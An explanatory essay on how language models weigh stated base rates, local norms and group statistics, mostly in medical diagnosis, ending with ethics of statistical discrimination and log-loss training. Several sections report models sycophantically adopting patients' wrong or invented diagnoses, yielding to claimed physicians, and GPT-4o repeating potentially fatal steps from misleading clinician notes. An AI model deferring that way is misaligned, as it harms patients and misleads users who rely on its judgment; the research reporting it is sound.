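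Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models contradict themselves. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When the researchers asked such related questions in separate chats, the answers broke the probability rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in about 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in only one of 30. A nurse who opens a new chat for each patient could therefore get answers that aren't consistent with any single malaria rate, even if each one looks reasonable.

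ProteinWorld doesn't test whether a model decides to use a figure, because the prompt labels the starting probabilities as the prior and asks for an update. The nurse's message doesn't label her 20% as a prior or ask for an update. The figure may appear between the patient's age and temperature, and the model has to work out that the figure should replace what it expected.

### A number in the patient's record

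*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) came closer to testing that decision. Zeng and Zhang used records of intensive-care patients to ask Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt contained the patient's current measurements and a risk estimate from the previous check, six hours earlier. For each of 4,574 checks, the researchers changed only that estimate, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

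Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's answer by 26 percentage points on average. In a repeat of the experiment with other patients, about drugs that support blood pressure, the increase was 24 points. The model clearly used the earlier estimate, but whether 26 points is too little or too much depends on what that estimate meant.

Suppose it had been a base rate and the model had adopted it completely. Bayes' rule would then give these answers:

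| Likelihood ratio of the patient's measurements | At a base rate of 10% | At a base rate of 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| 4 | 31% | 97% | 67 points |
| 19 | 68% | 99% | 32 points |
| 1/19 | 1% | 32% | 32 points |

When the measurements favor neither outcome, the answer should match the base rate, so it should move by the full 80 percentage points. Strong evidence in either direction makes the shift smaller, because one of the two answers is already close to 0% or 100%. The shift in log-odds is 4.4 in every row, so log-odds are a better scale than percentages for testing how fully a model uses a stated base rate.

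An average of 26 points would therefore amount to complete adoption only if the typical patient's measurements were even more decisive than a positive result on the 95% accurate malaria test. They were far less decisive for this model, whose AUC without the earlier estimates was 0.545, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A model that extracts so little from the evidence should rely heavily on a good base rate.

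But the prompt presented the number as the model's own previous assessment of the same patient, with the reasons left blank, not as a base rate. That assessment would have rested on earlier measurements, and the current data already summarised the past 24 hours, the patient's whole time in intensive care. Treating the old estimate as a prior and updating on the current data would count many of the same measurements twice, as with the fever in the malaria example. On this reading, the number deserved very little weight, and 26 points was too much.

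On any reading, the model's answer should rise or stay the same when the supplied risk rises and nothing else changes. In 30% of cases, Qwen3-8B's answer fell at least once as the supplied risk rose through the five values.

Zeng and Zhang also tested two warnings on ordinary runs, where the earlier estimate was the model's real one rather than a planted number. The first was an instruction to judge the current evidence first, and the second was a caution that the earlier assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident. Each reduced the influence of the earlier estimate by little more than one percentage point. Neither made the predictions more accurate, and the second increased the average error by 0.4 points. A general warning doesn't identify which estimates are bad, so the model may discount good ones too.

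When the researchers made a patient's breathing much worse, the same model's estimate rose by 45 points on average, but an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. This is partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but some of the difference remained after the researchers corrected for that. Even with a perfect base rate, such a model would tend to give estimates that are too high for patients who got worse and then recovered.

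These results come from a small model with its visible reasoning switched off, and ProteinWorld shows how much that can matter. In the ordinary runs, eight models of up to 32 billion parameters all did worse on average when they saw their previous assessment. Only Qwen3-8B received the planted numbers, which are the closest thing to a stated base rate.

### A described setting

Users often imply base rates by describing where they work, as in "I'm in a small rural clinic", and leave the model to supply the numbers. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in August 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the model the patient's history and scan captions for each of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

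| What the prompt said about the setting | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| A quiz in which rare diseases are more likely | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| A primary care clinic | 52.8% | 59.9% |

In one case, a woman had a pelvic infection caused by actinomyces, an uncommon bacterium. Claude missed it when the prompt gave no setting and listed it first when the prompt mentioned the quiz. In another, Claude correctly listed a very rare glomus tumour of the breast, but when the prompt placed the patient in primary care, it instead suggested three more familiar growths, including breast cancer.

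Both shifts were in the right direction, because rare diseases are more common in a radiology quiz than in clinical practice, including primary care. Accuracy fell in the primary care version only because the description was false. Fukushima and colleagues misleadingly compare that condition to data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in a model's training data. Claude responded sensibly to the prompt, and a doctor who believed the same description would probably have made some of the same mistakes.

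Two other factors could explain part of the gain. The quiz had already published the cases and their answers, so mentioning it may have helped Claude recall them. Besides describing a setting, the quiz prompt also gave the model the goal of getting the answer right. The gain in first-place diagnoses, from 186 cases to 194, was small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the overall improvement came from correct answers in second or third place.

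The experiment can't show whether Claude shifted by the right amount, because nobody knows the true frequency of each disease in the quiz. Fukushima and colleagues suggest giving models databases of regional and hospital prevalence, which would make that check possible, but they didn't try it.

### A place name

A place name gives a model even less information, because the model must already have learned which diseases are common there and must apply that to the diagnosis. In *Large language models and their performance for the diagnosis of histoplasmosis*, Nacher, Françoise and Adenis (2025) tested this with 20 descriptions of patients who had HIV and histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that doctors often miss. In March 2025, they asked several chatbots for possible diagnoses, then changed every patient's location to Indianapolis, a well-known hotspot for the fungus.

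With the original locations, ChatGPT 4.0 listed histoplasmosis or a fungal infection for 14 of the 20 patients, ChatGPT 3.5 for 15, and Gemini and DeepSeek for only three each. Changing the location to Indianapolis made no difference to the results for ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini or DeepSeek. ChatGPT 4.0 revised its diagnoses "with 16 of the 20 vignettes", which probably means that it now listed either diagnosis for 16 patients, two more than before.

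A small effect might even be correct, because ten of the patients came from a hospital group in French Guiana and histoplasmosis is common in much of South America. For them, the move was from one high-risk place to another. A large jump could have meant that the model connects the fungus with Indianapolis because so much of the writing about it is American. Nacher and colleagues cite research in which models' correct diagnoses tracked how much people had written about a disease rather than how common it was. Their own test can't distinguish better diagnosis from a habit of suggesting histoplasmosis, because all 20 patients had it.

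An earlier test moved patients in the opposite direction, from places where their disease occurs to San Francisco. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemini Ultra on 52 cases from an existing dataset. The model identified 61.5% of the diseases from the full description but only 46.8% from symptoms alone. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the location, and it fell least when the description included both the symptoms and the patient's risk factors.

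The study marked the San Francisco answers correct only if they matched the original disease, so some of the "errors" were good uses of a base rate. A tropical infection is less likely in San Francisco, and a model that accounts for location should name it less often. Risk factors can keep the diagnosis plausible anywhere, which would explain why they reduced the drop.

Models' own explanations are weaker evidence. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* describes an 81-year-old suburban man with a high fever and confusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 identified West Nile virus and mentioned that living in a suburb exposes people to mosquitoes. OpenAI's o3-mini considered a brain infection but didn't take the suburb into account. Without a second version of the case set somewhere else, we can't tell whether the suburb changed the diagnosis or only appeared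 in the explanation.

Developers have since replaced all of the models in these tests of settings and places. The results show that describing a setting or place can change a model's answers, but the results are a poor guide to how much a current model's answers would change.

### Falling back on common diagnoses

A model can also rely on its learned prior when the patient's symptoms should have overruled it. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* introduces DiagRare, a set of 696 cases covering 58 diseases. Each case states which findings are present and absent, so a model can deduce the disease. Five leading models got between 31.6% and 100% of the cases right.

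In 278 of its 476 errors, the weakest model gave the same common diagnosis, even though the patients had 45 different diseases among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a subtler mistake, sometimes ranking another diagnosis above the correct rare disease. It included the correct disease among its top three answers 99.7% of the time but put it first only 86.3% of the time.

The paper attributes this to a bias toward common diseases. That fits the pattern, but a weak model might also repeat one familiar answer because it can't solve the case. When the findings fit two diseases equally well, the more common one should be ranked first. Ranking a common disease first is an error in DiagRare because the listed findings are supposed to be enough to identify the right diagnosis.

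Telling Claude which findings the patient didn't have raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 97.0%, while adding findings the patient did have lowered it. This is possibly because many symptoms of a rare disease also occur in common ones, whereas the absence of a symptom can rule out a common disease. The result suggests that the nurse might get more accurate answers if she also tells the model what she looked for and didn't find.

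### One detail about a trip

The opposite error is letting a striking detail outweigh the base rate. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar gave 100 short cases to 22 models available in June 2026. Each case had two versions, one with a single added detail such as a trip, an exposure to an animal or a relative's illness. The detail was meant to suggest a less likely diagnosis without making it the most likely one. The models chose from four options, with reasoning modes switched off.

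On 21 of the cases, the researchers compared the models with 47 clinicians and medical students. Both groups almost never picked the tempting diagnosis without the extra detail. When the detail was included, the clinicians picked that diagnosis 27.8% of the time and the models 84.9%. Even the best models did worse than the clinicians, with GPT-5.5 at 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.1%.

The study's example shows why these figures need care. A 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The study counts an ordinary respiratory infection as the correct answer and malaria as the mistake. But the trip changes the reference class from young men with a fever to those who have also just been in Nigeria. Suppose, using invented numbers, that malaria causes one in 5,000 fevers at an American clinic and that such a trip has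 a likelihood ratio of 500. The chance of malaria is then about 9%. A virus is still more likely, but the man needs a malaria test that day. A model that answers "malaria" gets the question wrong but might still give useful advice.

The clinicians' answers add to the doubt about the official diagnoses. Nadkarni and Omar defend these diagnoses by noting that clinicians chose them 86.3% of the time, but that figure is for the versions without the detail. With the detail, agreement fell to 54.6%. The large gap between models and clinicians is still hard to dismiss, since both answered the same questions.

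Changing the instructions made a big difference. The next table shows pooled results for the three strongest models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) on all 100 cases.

| Instruction | Chose the tempting diagnosis without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 22.6% | 50.7% |
| Prioritise base rates and the full picture | 15.9% | 25.6% |
| Avoid missing rare or serious diseases | 42.2% | 73.5% |

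The instruction about base rates cut the effect of the detail from 28 points to about 10. For Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy was 75% with or without the detail. The instruction seems to have worked better than the failed warnings in intensive care, but it also came close to identifying the misleading detail, because it named travel, animals and family history as things that shouldn't decide the answer unless they changed the probability. The tasks and models also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

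The instruction could also do harm that this study could not detect. The researchers removed or rewrote any case in which the detail pointed to the correct diagnosis, so a model that ignored every trip would have got a perfect score, even though it would miss malaria in a real traveller. The instruction also doesn't supply the base rates, so the model still has to rely on its own estimate of how common each disease is, which may be wrong for the nurse's clinic.

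### Accepting a wrong claim

A model that readily adopts local figures may also readily adopt mistakes. Most of the evidence on this concerns false diagnoses and false medical facts, which a model can often check against what it knows. The percentages below show what makes models accept such false claims. They don't measure how often a model would accept a wrong local rate, because it usually can't check a figure like a clinic's malaria rate.

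*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early study, tested claims made in documents rather than by users. It gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, along with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. When the document was wrong and the model had answered correctly without it, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude's greater resistance to errors didn't make it reject correct information.

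The models were less likely to follow a document when its figure was further from their own answer, and when they had been more confident in that answer. Both tendencies are usually sensible, but they would make a model less likely to follow a nurse's correct figure for a clinic with an unusual malaria rate.

Patients can mislead a model without saying anything false. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated patients who had settled on a wrong diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, but still mentioned the rest. Across 1,273 exam cases, this lowered the accuracy of six older models by 7 to 39 percentage points. Changing the prompt helped little. Accuracy recovered by 10 to 39 points for most models when a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis. Separating the conversation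 from the diagnosis may have helped, but o1-mini was also built for careful reasoning and may simply have been better at diagnosis.

Newer models are better at resisting a patient's wrong diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was similar to the right one, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. When patients claimed to have diseases that don't exist, Gemma-3-27B accepted the claim half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

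Manoranjan and colleagues count every move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. That's slightly too strict when the patient's diagnosis is plausible, because a hunch can be weak evidence about how the illness feels. But that doesn't justify moving towards an invented disease, or changing a diagnosis when the patient merely expresses doubt. A patient who expressed doubt without naming any disease changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who did name one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about similar diseases, and in most of those it moved to something the patient hadn't suggested, so it seems to have reacted more to the disagreement than to the claim.

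The most persuasive patients said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. Models accepted their diagnosis 43.0% of the time. In effect, these patients were arguing that the usual base rates didn't apply to them. People with rare diseases have such histories, but so do many people without a rare disease, and the history doesn't indicate which rare disease a patient might have.

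Models also respond differently depending on who makes a claim and when. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials in which users made false medical claims to five open models. Models endorsed the claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the first question, and 7.0% of the time when the user made it after the model had already answered correctly. The two rates measure slightly different things, since the second counts only models that started out right, and Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study found the opposite pattern. Still, a nurse who mentions her 20% after the first answer may get a different response from one who includes it at the start.

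When users challenged the model's answer, the odds that it would give in were 2.6 times as high if they claimed to be physicians as if they claimed to be laypeople, but only 1.2 times as high if they claimed to be nurses. Some extra trust in doctors is reasonable on medical facts, but less so on a local malaria rate, which the nurse who keeps the register may know better than the physician.

When a false claim came in the first message, invented sources made models more likely to accept it, raising the rate from 2.0% with no source to 3.1% with several. When the claim came after the model had answered, invented sources lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning suggests that this was because they examined the sources more closely when they already had an answer to compare them with. A fake citation for a malaria rate might therefore be most likely to mislead a model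 in the first message. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions helped, but models still gave in to 6.3% of later challenges.

A model that never accepted a clinician's view would avoid these errors but lose a lot of useful information. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked alone, then received a clinician's notes with instructions to still do its own analysis. Notes from an expert made models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis, while misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely. The first figure overstates the models' skill, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis and a model could copy it.

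The averages combine very different results. Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. They lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the misleading notes recommended dangerous next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a death, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

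Lopez and colleagues found that stating the clinician's uncertainty restored accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading notes, and kept the benefit of expert notes. Unlike a general warning to distrust earlier assessments, it gave the model information about the particular notes it was reading. A nurse can do the same by writing "about 20%, but I haven't counted".

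## Regional norms and base rates about groups of people

Users also tell models about local customs. A doctor who wants help with breaking bad news might write, "Here, the family hears first." The doctor could mean that families there are usually told first, which is a base rate. The doctor could also mean that people there think this is right, or that the hospital's rules allow it. A model should treat each of these differently.

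### Three meanings of a local norm

Psychologists separate descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of). *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) gives "People often run in the park" as a descriptive example and "You should share with others" as an injunctive one. Laws, hospital policies and shortages also limit what people do, and users often describe these limits in the same words they use for norms.

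Suppose the doctor's patient is a 70-year-old woman with advanced cancer. The doctor's sentence could mean any of these:

| Kind of norm | What the doctor may mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Four in five patients here ask the doctor to speak to a relative first | Count the requests of similar patients |
| What people approve of | Most people here think it cruel to give a patient such news directly | Survey them |
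| What rules or supplies allow | Hospital policy says relatives must hear first | Read the policy |

How common a practice is in a group works like a base rate. It depends on the reference class, since older cancer patients may have different habits from young accident victims. Facts about the individual can also outweigh it. Suppose this woman came alone and asked for her results. If 60% of patients who want to hear the news themselves do that, but only 5% of patients who want a relative to hear first do, the likelihood ratio is 1/12. The chance that she wants a relative to hear first falls from 80% to 25%.

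People's approval is also a fact, but it gives the doctor a reason to act only when combined with a moral premise. If doctors ought to follow the community's sense of kindness, the survey result favours telling the relatives. If patients ought to decide who hears about their illness, the doctor should ask the woman, and her neighbours' opinions are only a clue to what she might say. A larger survey can't settle which premise is right. When a model treats approval as a base rate, its answer relies on one of these premises as an unstated assumption.

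Rules and resources are facts to check. If the doctor is 80% sure that the policy requires staff to tell relatives first, someone should read the policy, because a compromise between two possible policies may comply with neither. Someone should also check which staff are available, because a plan for a palliative-care nurse to join the conversation fails if the hospital has no such nurse.

What people commonly do can also conflict with what they approve of. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), people then tend to do what others do. In one field experiment, they littered more in places that already had litter. One explanation is that people rarely get punished for doing what everyone else does. Every doctor at a hospital might therefore keep quiet with patients even though most of them privately disapprove. The model could usefully ask, "Do patients usually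 request that, do families expect it, or is it hospital policy?"

### Whether models follow a stated norm

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate, which is impolite in Egypt according to the Cultural Atlas, the educational website that supplied the norms. The models had to say whether the behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither, given the country, the country plus a general value, or the exact rule.

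The best models got 51–56% right when given only the country, and 59–63% when also given the value. When given the exact rule, GPT-4 got 87.6%, though it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write the stories. Mistral-7B, the next best, got 81.8%, and two human judges got 95.6%. On stories that neither followed nor broke a norm, the best models averaged only 42% even when given the rule, while the humans got 98%. These models are now very old, and later ones do better with a stated rule.

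Unlike that test, *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models would question the rules they were given, by including false ones. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 situations, also based on the Cultural Atlas. For a birthday party in Indonesia, for example, the true norm is that hosts don't open presents immediately, and the false one is that they do. The table shows how often three open models wrote advice that matched the documented norm.

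| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The models retained what they had learned about the country. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama's and Gemma's access to the false norm at every layer of the network, the models gave good advice in 88.9% and 85.7% of the cases they had got right when given only the country, compared with 25.5% and 17.6% without the intervention.

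The way the prompt presented the false norm greatly affected the answers. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, the share of good answers fell to between 5.0% and 7.5%. When the user added a doubt about the norm, the share rose to 43.2% for Llama, 59.5% for Gemma and 91.0% for Qwen. Models may therefore be less likely to challenge a local norm from a retrieved document than the same claim from a hesitant user.

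These results don't show that deferring to users is a mistake. CultureLens treats the Cultural Atlas as correct, but a woman in Jakarta who says her family opens presents at once is a better source on her own family than the atlas. The benchmark would penalise a model for believing her. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to resist false norms could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

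Models' own expectations are often a poor alternative. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did, and correlated weakly with them across societies, at between 0.23 and 0.33 on average. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about differences in those norms.

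Underestimating the differences is partly reasonable. Someone who barely knows which societies are stricter makes smaller errors by guessing near the average, for the same reason that shrinkage helps with small counts. With a correlation of 0.3, the squared error is lowest when the estimated differences are about 0.3 times the real ones. The models' differences were 0.43 to 0.49 times the real ones, so their estimates were too spread out for such a weak correlation. A user who knows the place can add a lot of information that the models lack.

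Naming a country adds less and doesn't always help. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that naming one improved the small model LLaMA-3-8B's answers on cultural benchmarks but made GPT-5's worse.

Spelling out the norms has a larger effect. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a trained model write down the norms that might apply to a question, then gave them to a second, smaller model. On 483 cultural questions, the share of answers that reflected at least one expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. An untrained version of the first model raised the share to 72.7%, so most of the gain came from stating norms at all.

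In the paper's main example, a user asks about sunscreen and the answer now includes advice on culturally appropriate clothing. This addition raises the score whether or not the user wanted it. A visitor might be grateful, but a resident who has chosen to dress differently might not be. Including the advice requires the further premise that the user wants to meet local expectations, much as the cancer patient's doctor needed a further premise.

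Users leave many norms unstated. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested whether small models could learn such norms from experience in simulated conversations set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A larger model played a local person who granted a request only if the small model behaved appropriately, and a judge scored the behaviour. Models that kept notes between conversations generally learned the norms and applied some of them in new situations. In the main experiment, the notes always included some from an earlier run of the same scenario, so part of the improvement came from remembering that run.

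### Recommending drugs a clinic can supply

A model can give medically sound advice that is useless locally. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's choice of anti-seizure drugs with the prescriptions of doctors at referral centres in Uganda. Two paediatric neurologists then reviewed the model's reasoning for 20 patients across 60 visits.

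The researchers call one recurring fault "drug availability blindness". The model recommended drugs that are hard to get locally and underused those on the local formulary, the list of drugs the health system provides. In one case, a neurologist agreed with the model's reasoning but also saw the sense in the Ugandan doctor's plan, because valproate was easier to get than levetiracetam and was on the national formulary. The neurologist suggested that clinicians tell the model before each visit which drugs the clinic has and the patient can afford.

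The study doesn't show how common this fault is. Rajesh and colleagues deliberately included many patients for whom the model had failed to match the doctor (13 of 20), and they don't give a count for each fault. Even in this sample, the neurologists accepted the model's answer in 104 of 120 judgments, so the model often wasn't medically wrong when it disagreed with the local doctor.

A developer could instead train the model on the clinic's past prescriptions, but these reflect both what doctors thought best and what they could obtain. Rajesh and colleagues warn that a model that matches local practice may also learn local shortages. If levetiracetam becomes cheap next year, a model that has learned that doctors here prescribe valproate will keep recommending it, while one that reads the current stock list can change its advice the same day.

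### Judging a person by a group's average

Using local rates that describe groups of people can be unfair even when the rates are accurate, but ignoring every group difference can also lead to errors. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that treats the sexes identically gets the law wrong. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models identify when a difference matters, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. They also separate questions of fact from questions of value, because a model may fail at each for different reasons.

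Suppose a landlord tells a model that 2% of adults in one neighbourhood have a theft conviction, compared with 1% in the rest of the city, and asks whether to reject an applicant from there. Rejecting the applicant on that basis would be what economists call statistical discrimination, which means judging someone by a group's average because information about the person is missing or hard to get. Rejecting everyone from the neighbourhood would turn away 98 people without a theft conviction for every 2 with one.

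Thresholds can turn a small difference between groups into a large difference in treatment. Suppose an insurer investigates any claim with more than a 10% chance of fraud, and a warning sign appears in 95% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. In a district where 1% of claims are fraudulent, the sign raises the probability of fraud to 16%, so the insurer investigates. In a district where 0.5% are fraudulent, the sign raises it to only 8.7%, so the insurer doesn't. The insurer therefore investigates 5% of honest claimants in the first district and none in the second.

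Philosophers disagree about whether judging people this way is wrong in itself, and *People are not coins* (2022) describes both views. Miller argues that whether a candidate deserves a job can't depend on statistics about the candidate's group, though statistics about the candidate are fair to use. An opponent replies that judging people individually also relies on generalisations. A good reference, for example, matters only because people with good references usually work well. This reply makes the two kinds of evidence less distinct, but people can earn a good reference and can't choose where they grew up.

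### Records that count policing

The landlord's figure may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose 5% of people in each of two neighbourhoods break a drug law in a given year. Police catch one in five offenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and one in twenty in the other. The records then show rates of 1% and 0.25%, a fourfold difference, even though people in both neighbourhoods break the law at the same rate. If the city uses these records to decide where to send patrols, the gap will persist.

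Malaria records have a similar weakness, because a clinic that tests more people finds more cases. But researchers can estimate the true malaria rate by running PCR tests on a random sample of residents, whereas no equivalent test exists for unreported drug offences.

Correcting the records may still leave a real difference between groups. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2011) cites figures from the mid-1990s, when Black arrest rates for homicide were more than ten times white rates in 23 of the 80 largest US cities. She accepts that arrest rates exaggerate the difference in offending, but says even strong critics of the police agree that some difference exists. She attributes it to the country's history of racial injustice and notes that Black people are also disproportionately the victims. Better data therefore wouldn't settle whether to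 apply such a rate to an individual.

### Whether moral stakes change what one may believe

In Gendler's best-known example, from 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member. Nearly all the attendants were Black and very few members were, so the base rate supported her assumption that he was an attendant. Gendler concludes that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

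Gendler also describes an insurance experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. People accepted higher premiums for riskier neighbourhoods, but most objected once they learned that risk was correlated with race. Gendler counts refusing to consider such figures as a loss of information, but she allows that someone could consider them and still decide that sharing the cost equally is fairer.

Other philosophers deny that reason and morality conflict here. According to the theory of moral encroachment, the evidence needed to justify a belief depends partly on whether the belief could wrong someone. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief that wrongs a person is never justified. They point out that if someone apologises for crossing the street to avoid you but still believes you are dangerous, the apology seems insincere, which suggests that the belief was part of the wrong. *Toward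 an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) uses the theory to argue that an algorithm that allocates health care may need stronger evidence for some beliefs about members of groups whose needs have been neglected.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment but also disagrees with Gendler. On her view, racist beliefs always involve some mistake about the evidence, so ordinary standards already condemn them. The Cosmos Club case fits this well, because the woman used the base rate and ignored the evidence about Franklin himself. He later wrote that all the attendants were in uniform, and he was wearing a suit. Suppose 95% of the Black men in the building were staff, but only 1% of staff were out of uniform at any moment and no members wore uniforms. The chance that a Black man in a suit was staff would be only 16%.

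But not every case contains such a mistake. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, imagine a club that has admitted only white members for years. This morning its racist owner had an unforeseeable change of heart and admitted its first non-white member. A visitor who knows the old policy assumes the new member is staff. The belief is false and insulting, but the visitor has excellent evidence for it.

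Goodsell and Hawthorne also argue that moral encroachment would have to change probabilities, because suspicions can be as offensive as firm beliefs. In one of their cases, a visitor to a company hears two women talking outside an office. He knows that very few women there are managers, so he thinks it unlikely that these two are. On ordinary reasoning the probability might be 1%, and moral encroachment might raise it to 30%. But if the company employs 100 women and the visitor knows that exactly one is a manager, giving each of them a 30% chance would mean expecting 30 managers.

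A model that changed its probabilities for moral reasons would lose its calibration in the same way. It can instead take the moral stakes into account when deciding what to do. In Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a greater harm from acting wrongly raises the probability needed to justify acting, but doesn't change the estimated probability. Mistaking a guest for a servant is a serious insult, while looking for someone in uniform takes a few seconds, so even a 95% chance that a man is a servant wouldn't justify handing him the coat check.

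Basu and Schroeder would answer that this leaves out the wrong done by the belief itself. The disagreement matters less for a chatbot than for a person, because a chatbot's statement about someone is an action that can hurt them. A chatbot can calculate that 2% of a neighbourhood's adults have a conviction and still decline to describe an applicant from there as a likely thief.

### Malaria by region and crime by neighbourhood

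A nurse who uses a regional malaria rate seems to do nothing wrong, while a landlord who uses a neighbourhood's crime rate often acts wrongly. Four features explain most of the difference.

- **Who pays for mistakes:** The nurse's patient benefits from a correct estimate and accepts the risk of a wrong one. The landlord gets the benefit of rejecting applicants, and honest applicants bear the cost.
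- **What happens next:** The nurse can test her patient within minutes, so the regional rate is only a starting point. The landlord has no test for future theft, and a rejected applicant gets no chance to prove the prediction wrong.
- **What the figure measures:** Surveys can check malaria rates against laboratory tests. Crime records depend on where the police look, and using them to direct patrols can reinforce the original error.
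- **What the prediction implies about the person:** Having malaria is nobody's fault. A prediction of theft holds someone responsible for what their neighbours chose to do.

The subject of a base rate doesn't always determine whether it has these features. An insurer that charges more in malarial regions makes healthy residents pay for a group average, much as the landlord does. A council that uses burglary figures to decide where to put street lights accuses nobody and benefits the neighbourhood's residents. A model therefore needs information about the user's decision as well as the rate's source.

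The features can also conflict. Suppose a blood bank turns away everyone who has recently visited a malarial region. The policy judges them by a group rate, and almost all of them are healthy. But a rejected donor loses little, while an infected donation could kill a patient who had no say. The policy is easy to defend until the blood bank can reliably test each donation, when it becomes much harder to defend.

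## Training a model to use local figures

Training determines how much weight a model gives to a local figure, such as a nurse's 20%. To change that weight, a developer needs to know what the training rewards and then supply examples in which using the figure well improves the model's predictions.

### What log loss rewards

Language models learn mainly by reducing log loss. For each word in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. Suppose the text describes a patient with a positive test at the 1% clinic and then gives the diagnosis. A model that puts malaria at 16% has a loss of 1.83 if the patient has malaria and 0.17 if not. Since 16% of such patients have malaria, its average loss is 0.44. The average would be 0.53 for an answer of 5% and 0.69 for an answer of 50%.

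Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no answer scores better on average than the true frequency. *Everything Is Prediction* describes next-word training in these terms, as estimating the probability of each word given the words before it. If those words include a stated base rate, the best answer is how often the outcome occurs among training cases with the same description and the same stated base rate.

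Suppose we train a model on the records of the 20,000 patients at the 1% and 25% clinics, and add a sentence to each record that gives the local malaria rate as either 1% or 25%. The table shows the answer with the lowest log loss after a positive test.

| How often the added sentence is right | Best answer if it gives 1% | Best answer if it gives 25% |
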